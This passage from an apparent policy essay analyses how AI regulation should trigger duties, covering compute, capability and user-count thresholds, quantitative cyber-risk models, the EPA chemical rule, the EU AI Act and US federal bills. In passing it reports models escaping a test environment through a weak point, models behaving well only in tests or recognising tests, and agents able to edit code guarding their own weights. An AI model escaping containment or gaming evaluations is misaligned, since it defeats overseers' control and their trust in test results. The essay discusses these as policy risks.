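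On these figures the attackers should choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if it wouldn't, they try A, which has a 30% chance of working. Protecting only against B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while protecting partly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The attackers' research also raises the chance that some attack succeeds from 60% to 72%.

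The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were good, but they led to the wrong plan because the probability of each attack depended on what the attackers could learn. This criticism probably matters more as AI improves, since a capable model could research in advance, with little effort, whether an attack would work. When nobody knows what attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend listing the plausible probabilities and choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad.

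Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability is better justified for accidents than for attacks. Nobody aims a wrong drug dose at a hospital because it lacks a pharmacist, and the number of past errors helps predict future ones. But some AI accidents may be different. No attacker directed the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026, yet they searched for a weak point and got out through it.

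### Probabilities that nobody can supply

We know every possible result of rolling a fair die and the chance of each. We know less about most technologies, but an engineer can often still give a range, such as a failure rate between 1% and 3%. Zanotti and colleagues find severe uncertainty in general-purpose AI, which means that even a range would be arbitrary.

Multiplying the three factors compounds the errors in their estimates. Suppose an analyst's estimate of each factor is typically ten times too high or too low, and the three errors are independent. The estimate of risk will typically be wrong by a factor of about 54. If all three errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

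This is a good reason to prefer a number that engineers can count, and probably the best reply to anyone who wants to replace compute with an estimate of risk. But a compute threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a line at 10^26 operations is right only for a particular value of R* ÷ (E × V). Lawmakers who choose that line are assuming such a value, whether or not they state it.

Brown and Cox's advice for unknown probabilities suggests instead that a regulator who mainly fears missing a dangerous model should set the threshold at the bottom of the plausible range. Suppose the regulator knows only that E × V lies somewhere within a tenfold range. If hazard grows with the square root of compute, the right threshold lies somewhere within a hundredfold range, say from 10^24 to 10^26. A threshold of 10^24 would catch many harmless models, so the duties at that level would have to be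 light.

### Following one kind of attack from start to finish

Since 2025, researchers have begun to estimate AI risks by describing a specific kind of attack and quantifying its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, which is to choose a representative scenario, list the events that lead from the hazard to the harm, and ask experts for the numbers that aren't available from records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack.

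One of their scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals break into a company, copy and encrypt its data, and demand money. The victims are companies with about 75 to 250 employees, and the attackers are gangs of about ten people who get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet. Without help from AI, the expected loss per year is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

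Records support some of these numbers better than others. To estimate that there were ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 known or presumed ransomware crews and assumed that 200 were the right size. They then estimated how many of those attacked smaller companies, both copied and encrypted data, and used a software flaw to get in. Their plausible range is one to 40 gangs. They settled on 200 attempts a year after calculating 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payment to keep going.

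The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at several steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator privileges and encrypting the files. Experts estimate each chance assuming that the attackers completed the previous step. This accounts for one kind of dependence that simply multiplying averages ignores.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks and asked how each number would change if a model could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware scenario. Because all nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. They then drew values from the experts' ranges 100,000 times and calculated the loss each time. The table shows the ransomware results from the simulated experts, giving the most likely value followed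 by the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | With the best AI of 2025 | With AI that can do every task in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total loss per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

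The most likely values in a column don't multiply to the total, because each comes from its own skewed distribution. For the same reason, these totals aren't comparable with the $102 million, which came from a single multiplication. Comparing the two columns with each other suggests that a more capable model would raise several factors at once. The human experts expected a much larger increase from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

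Murray and colleagues also use logarithms to divide an increase in risk among its causes. If AI doubled the number of gangs and quadrupled their success rate, losses would rise eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra gangs would account for a third of the rise and the higher success rate for two-thirds. No single factor was the main cause across the nine scenarios. AI increased the estimated loss in seven of them. The researchers suspect that the decreases in the other two came partly from the simulated experts, whose ranges were often too narrow.

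The study advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. Its scenarios assume that criminals can use all of the AI's abilities, so a developer's safeguards don't affect the result, and they leave out any improvement in companies' defences. Like other studies, it also leaves out links between the factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that most current models treat all parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, even though five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45.

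Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters how much risk a specific AI capability would bring. In their scenario, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write, within three months, the rare kind of exploit that made WannaCry possible. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times as high as without further progress in AI. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times as high. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and the survey ended before Anthropic's Mythos models showed how quickly AI was getting better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as a guide to the order of magnitude.

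Even rough figures like these can help find H*. If a government decided that a 41% chance of such a worm was intolerable, it would know which ability to test for and roughly how widespread that ability could be before the risk became too high. It could then repeat the estimate with better defences or a different release policy to see whether the answer changed.

The method is slow, though. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give about 50 estimates with reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them, which takes weeks or months. No regulator could do this for every new model, so regulators need a method that takes much less work to choose which models to assess this way.

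## What a trigger that covers all three factors would need

American chemical plants already work under a trigger that takes account of their surroundings. Since 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants to plan for accidental releases if they hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical in one process, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine. Crossing that threshold quantity brings a plant into the programme. How much its owner must then do depends on who is within reach of a release, whether past accidents have hurt anyone and what kind of process it is, according to the online text of the rule, eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*.

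### Two plants with the same chlorine

Suppose two companies each keep 20 tons of chlorine in a single tank. If either tank burst in the worst conditions, the cloud would be dangerous up to five miles away. One plant is a mile from a school. The other is in a desert, eight miles from the nearest building, and has had no accident in the past five years that hurt anyone outside its fence.

The desert plant qualifies for Program 1, the lightest of three levels. Its owner must document the worst case, list any accidents, coordinate with the local emergency services and certify that no further measures are necessary. The plant near the school falls under Program 3, because the public is within five miles and the process is subject to the federal workplace-safety standard for highly hazardous chemicals. Its owner needs a management system, a fuller hazard assessment, a detailed prevention programme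 and an emergency response programme with exercises. Program 2 is for plants that have the public within reach, or have had a recent accident, but are neither subject to that standard nor in a listed higher-risk industry.

The plant's level can change even if the chlorine stays the same. If someone builds houses three miles from the desert tank, the plant no longer qualifies for Program 1, and its owner has to meet the stricter requirements and update the plan.

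The test for exposure is crude, because one farmhouse inside the five miles has the same effect as a town. The rule also largely ignores differences in vulnerability, since a school or hospital has the same effect as an office block. It does cover some coping capacity, as even the desert plant must coordinate with local responders. But the owner can apply the test with a map and a standard calculation, and an inspector can check the result.

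Some plants avoid the programme by holding less of the chemical. According to *Accidental Release Prevention Risk Management (RM) Rule*, a guide to the requirements, the rule has probably reduced risk more through this kind of avoidance than by regulating specific processes. A plant that keeps 2,000 pounds of chlorine instead of 20 tons is less dangerous to its neighbours, though it may need more deliveries, which the rule doesn't cover. Avoiding a compute threshold by using a more efficient algorithm has no such benefit, because the developer has fewer duties for a model with the same capability.

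AI also has nothing as simple as the five-mile circle. The nearest equivalent is a separate worst case for each way a model could cause harm. If a model can't give useful help with a pathogen, its worst case may be limited to its users and the systems connected to it. If it can, the worst case covers everyone, and a remote location wouldn't justify the lightest duties. A model's capabilities would therefore have to be tested before any count of the people it could harm.

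### The EU's second route

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission look beyond training compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a general-purpose model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the models the 10^25 presumption is meant to catch. The provider of that model then has the same duties as if the model had crossed the threshold.

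Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision. Four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth is the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

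Most of these criteria describe the hazard or help predict it. The tools and the two counts of users describe exposure. None of the seven describes vulnerability, so the Commission could apply the whole list and treat a model used by 50 million lonely teenagers the same as one used by 50 million programmers.

The business count doesn't distinguish between kinds of business, so ten thousand freelance designers satisfy the presumption but 9,000 hospitals and insurers don't. The presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the rest. That makes the route flexible, but a developer can't work out in advance whether it applies.

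The Act also lets providers contest a systemic-risk classification. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Before August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, a designation would have had little force. The Commission's speed will now matter as much as its criteria, and the ten months it needed to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act are not encouraging. The Commission can specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, so it might be able to add vulnerability to them without new legislation.

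### What a threshold can measure

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between compute, capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold serves as an initial filter. A capability threshold is the main trigger for extra safety measures, up to pausing a model's development. Because a risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, it is the best test in principle, but it is not yet reliable.

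A risk threshold applies the same unit to different harms, which other thresholds can't easily do. If a company sets one capability limit for hacking and another for biology without estimating the risk at each, it may accept a 1% chance of a disaster from one and a 0.01% chance from the other without anyone noticing. But a company that knows the risk threshold has a reason to produce an estimate just below it.

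Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely that harm was. Companies that set thresholds this way in effect assume the worst about exposure and vulnerability, so the thresholds can be too strict if malicious actors can't get access to the model or society has good defences. The commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 allowed companies to define thresholds more broadly, by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used.

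The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts convened by the state's governor, sorts thresholds differently. Developer thresholds concern the company, such as its number of employees. Cost thresholds concern what went into the model, including compute. Model thresholds concern performance on tests, and impact thresholds concern what happens after release, such as the number of commercial users. The group thought generic facts about a company were a poor basis for regulation. It considered compute the most attractive cost measure, but thought it was best combined with other measures. It found tests of risk and measures of impact promising but harder to put into practice.

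Of these four types, only impact thresholds measure exposure directly. None measures vulnerability directly, but an impact threshold based on actual injuries would reflect it, because fragile people and systems suffer more injuries.

The legislature combined a compute threshold with a developer threshold. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, the figure had risen to $500 million, and the bill no longer let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Who should be covered is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists coverage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

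In comments on the experts' draft, the legal research institute LawAI proposed judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and can be updated. A compute threshold is clear and fairly hard to circumvent, but it tracks risk poorly. A user count tracks one part of risk and is easier to dispute. A risk estimate would track risk best but is the easiest to manipulate. LawAI recommended using compute as an initial filter, combined with capability evaluations, exemptions and several tiers of duties.

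### A trigger in four stages

A trigger could use each measure when it becomes available and attach duties suited to how much it reveals. The table gives one version. Its compute figures are illustrative, and lawmakers would have to choose their own.

| When | Measure | Who supplies it | Duty it starts | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned training compute | The developer, with cloud companies' records as a check | Above 10^24 FLOP, a short standard test before release. Above 10^25, notice to the regulator, protection of the weights and a plan for full tests | Training a small model on a large one's answers; leaving stages out of the count |
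| Before release or internal use | Capability and propensity for each harm pathway | The developer and independent testers | Safeguards, restricted access or a delay | Making little effort to bring out the model's abilities; training it to behave well only in tests |
| After release | Number of users; number and share of agents that can alter critical systems | Companies that run or deploy the model; sites that host open weights | Incident reports, audits and an assessment of the risks to the people reached | Splitting one service into several; counting only people with accounts |
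| Every year | Speed of software repairs, coverage of DNA screening, time hospitals need to recover | Security researchers, sector regulators and the owners of the systems | New capability limits for developers; repair duties for owners | Claiming backups that nobody has tested; preparing specially for an announced drill |

The trigger should start with compute because a duty to guard a model against theft has to begin before the model exists. The count should include every stage of training, but a developer can still evade the threshold by training a large model, having it generate millions of answers and training a much smaller model on them. The EU counts the operations used to generate the answers, but those may be far fewer than the operations used to train the large model. Models specialised in biology need a lower threshold. President Biden's revoked executive order set one at 10^23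 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The trigger would measure hazard mainly through tests before release. These have to cover propensity as well as capability, and they should take place before a developer uses the model internally, not just before customers get it. A regulator can make the tests harder to game by letting outside testers work on the model for weeks, with its refusals switched off for capability tests and left on for propensity tests. Models that recognise when someone is testing them are a harder problem. Testers can compare a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, but only after someone has begun using it.

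After release, the regulator needs information that developers often don't have. A hospital knows that its model can place drug orders, so the hospital or the company that sold it the system should have to report that permission. The regulator could follow the Zalando ruling on user numbers and assume the larger figure unless the company can support a smaller one. It could also add up the users of all services that run on the same model, so that a company couldn't avoid a threshold of ten million users by offering two apps with six million each.

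The yearly review would cover vulnerability. Its results would usually change the capability limits used in the tests before release, rather than single out one model. If 80% of hospitals could restore their records within two days, the limit for hacking skill might rise. If several DNA suppliers had stopped screening orders, the limit for biology would fall. The regulator should also be able to order those suppliers to resume screening, which would probably be cheaper than making every developer compensate for the lack of it.

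Stages that only narrow the selection can do harm. Suppose the compute filter selects 90% of dangerous models and the tests recognise 90% of those. Together they find 81%, so adding the tests reduces false alarms but also leaves more dangerous models unaddressed. If reports of fast-growing use, serious incidents and alerts from outside researchers then bring in half of the missed models, the share rises to 90.5%. Each stage therefore needs to be able to add models that earlier stages missed, as the EU's designation power does.

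### Three models under the staged trigger

The table applies the trigger to three invented models. The first is a frontier model that its developer uses only internally. The second answers medical questions in a free app, like the one considered under exposure. The third is an efficiently trained coding model that is nearly as good at finding software flaws as the previous year's frontier models. Its developer plans to publish it with open weights.

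| | Internal frontier model | Health app | Open-weight coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reach | No public users; 2,000 agents edit the company's code | 50 million people a month | Unknown once published |
| California's 10^26 threshold | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU's 10^25 presumption | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
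| Before training | Notice and protection of the weights | Nothing | A short test becomes due before release |
| Before release or internal use | Full tests before the agents start work | Nothing | A high score on the short test leads to full tests and a delay |
| After release | Report on what the agents can alter | User count leads to audits and incident reports | Few reliable data |
| Yearly review | Stricter limits if outside defences are weak | Attention to who relies on the app | Limits depend on how fast owners install repairs |

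Before training, compute is nearly sufficient as a trigger for the internal model. At later stages, the trigger also needs to account for the agents' permissions, because 2,000 agents that can edit the code protecting the model's own weights are more dangerous than 2,000 that can only suggest changes.

The staged trigger would not apply to the health app until the app had enough users. Suppose the threshold is ten million users a month, the app gains five million a month, each user asks one question a month and one answer in 100,000 injures someone. The app injures 50 people in its first month and 100 in its second, when it reaches the threshold. Duties under the staged trigger would therefore start after 150 injuries. That is much better than never, but a rule on medical advice could apply from the first day, because the developer knows what the app is for, so a trigger for general-purpose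 models is a poor replacement for rules on particular uses.

The coding model is the hardest case because nobody can recall its weights once they are published, so the useful duties have to apply before then. The short test gives the regulator one chance to find the problem. If the model scores too high, its developer might have to give defenders access to it for several months before publishing the weights, as in one of the release policies that Halstead and Righetti asked experts about.

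Even that protection wouldn't last. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer could train the same coding model a year later with 10^24 operations and avoid the test. Lowering the threshold each year would help for a while, but it would mean testing more and more harmless models. Eventually the world's software would have to be secure enough that the model could do little harm.

### Certainty, cost, delay and success

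Companies can plan around a fixed compute threshold years ahead, which is a serious argument for keeping one. A trigger that depends on tests, users and other people's defences is much harder to predict. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal bill that defined an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, and Congress would have to approve it. Developers would have had plenty of warning of any change, but algorithms are improving so quickly that the definition could have become obsolete before Congress voted.

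Chemical companies have managed with duties that depend on their surroundings, largely because the EPA's rule specifies exactly how to measure the distance and what happens when the result changes. A regulator could make a staged trigger similarly clear by publishing its counting methods, changing capability limits on one fixed date a year and giving several months' notice, except in an emergency. A developer that spends $100 million on a model still might not know whether it can release the model, but a drug company running a clinical trial faces the same uncertainty.

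The cost of testing depends on how many models reach the expensive stages. Suppose 200 models a year need a short test at $20,000 each, 40 need full tests at $1 million each, and five need a slow expert estimate of risk at $4 million each. The total is $64 million. Putting all 200 through the full tests and the expert estimate would cost $1 billion. These figures are invented, but screening would save money as long as the early tests are cheap and show that most models need no further testing.

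A more serious constraint may be staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. A trigger that sent 40 models a year for full tests would lose much of that advantage. If CAISI could test only ten, the other 30 would either wait or be released untested, and a narrower trigger that CAISI had enough staff to handle would be better.

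Any trigger design has to deal with late data on exposure and vulnerability. A staged trigger does this by basing early duties only on data available by then, and the health app shows the drawback of this approach. A regulator could reduce the delay by accepting forecasts from companies that already have a large audience.

The remaining objection is that a count of users penalises success. A company might build a safe product, attract 50 million people and face audits that its less popular and less careful competitor avoids. It might even limit its growth to stay just below the threshold. Revenue tests have the same problem, and so far lawmakers have accepted it. The audits are easier to justify for the popular company, because the same rate of mistakes would hurt far more people. Still, the duties should increase gradually with reach, and a good safety record should reduce them. The EPA's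 rule counts five years without a harmful accident in a plant's favour, though only if nobody is within reach of an accident.

A company could also avoid duties by turning away vulnerable users. That might be good if it meant fewer children used a chatbot built for adults, but a health app that blocked elderly patients who had nobody else to ask would lower its measured risk while leaving those patients worse off.

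### The simpler remedy of a lower line

Anthropic (2026) proposed a much simpler change in its June Advanced AI Framework. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, those developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

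On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller companies and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold would cover less capable systems because it is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He also argued that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily.

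Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $2 million compliance programme takes 20% of a $10 million budget but 0.2% of a $1 billion one. This objection applies to a threshold based on compute alone, like the EU's 10^25 FLOP, but not to Anthropic's proposal, which exempts any company below both financial limits. Under that proposal, a startup that spends $50 million a year on research and earns $20 million could train a model above 10^25 FLOP without being covered.

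The figure of 10^27 also needs qualifying. Anthropic disclosed four days later that frontier Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations. The proposed threshold is less than ten times lower than the compute used for those models, not 100 times lower. IT之家 reports Sam McCandlish's view that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic would still benefit if the rules slowed its large competitors, so its willingness to be regulated doesn't prove that the threshold is in the right place.

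The financial limits address Sacks's objection about smaller companies but leave a gap in safety. A small, well-organised group could train an efficient model, publish the weights and escape the rules however dangerous the model was. Removing the limits would close some of that gap but make the objection much stronger. The staged trigger is meant to avoid this choice by requiring only a cheap test from small developers at first, though a company whose model did badly on it would still face the larger costs that follow.

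A lower compute threshold would be quicker to adopt than the staged trigger and would fix the most obvious failure, which is that 10^26 now misses frontier models. It would cover the internal model in the example if the developer is large, but not the health app or the coding model. It would also need lowering again soon as algorithms improve. Anthropic's framework addresses vulnerability, but outside the trigger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework's second part as investments in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks.

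Lawmakers could adopt the lower threshold first and add the later stages as they learn how to measure them. A government that doesn't yet know how many AI agents can access its hospitals' records isn't ready to regulate by that number, but it could start collecting it.

### The federal bills of late 2026

The best-specified trigger in the recent federal bills combines compute and money. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives two higher tiers, both measured over 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

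Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to pay a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk. The duties would therefore increase in stages with the developer's finances, not with the model's capability or reach. A company that spent $10 billion on a model nobody used would face more duties than one that spent $900 million on a very widely used model.

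That version would also let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which the official would need if the compute required for a given capability keeps falling. The bill's emergency power is also limited, because it lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict only a "frontier model". The Secretary could not use it to stop a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if that model posed an imminent danger.

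Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before public release, so the tests would cover even a model that never leaves the company.

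*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act's rules for "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold. The bill's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so they had time to choose a trigger that doesn't depend on compute alone. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development. Such limits would address the hazard before anyone knew how far a model would reach.

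The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover exposure and vulnerability without measuring either in advance. If a model's agents damaged the records of 100 hospitals, the developer would presumably owe more than if they damaged one hospital's, and more again if the hospitals had no backups. That gives developers a reason to find out where their models are running and how well those places could recover. The rule works only if victims can trace the damage to the model and the developer can afford to pay, neither of which is likely after a large enough catastrophe.
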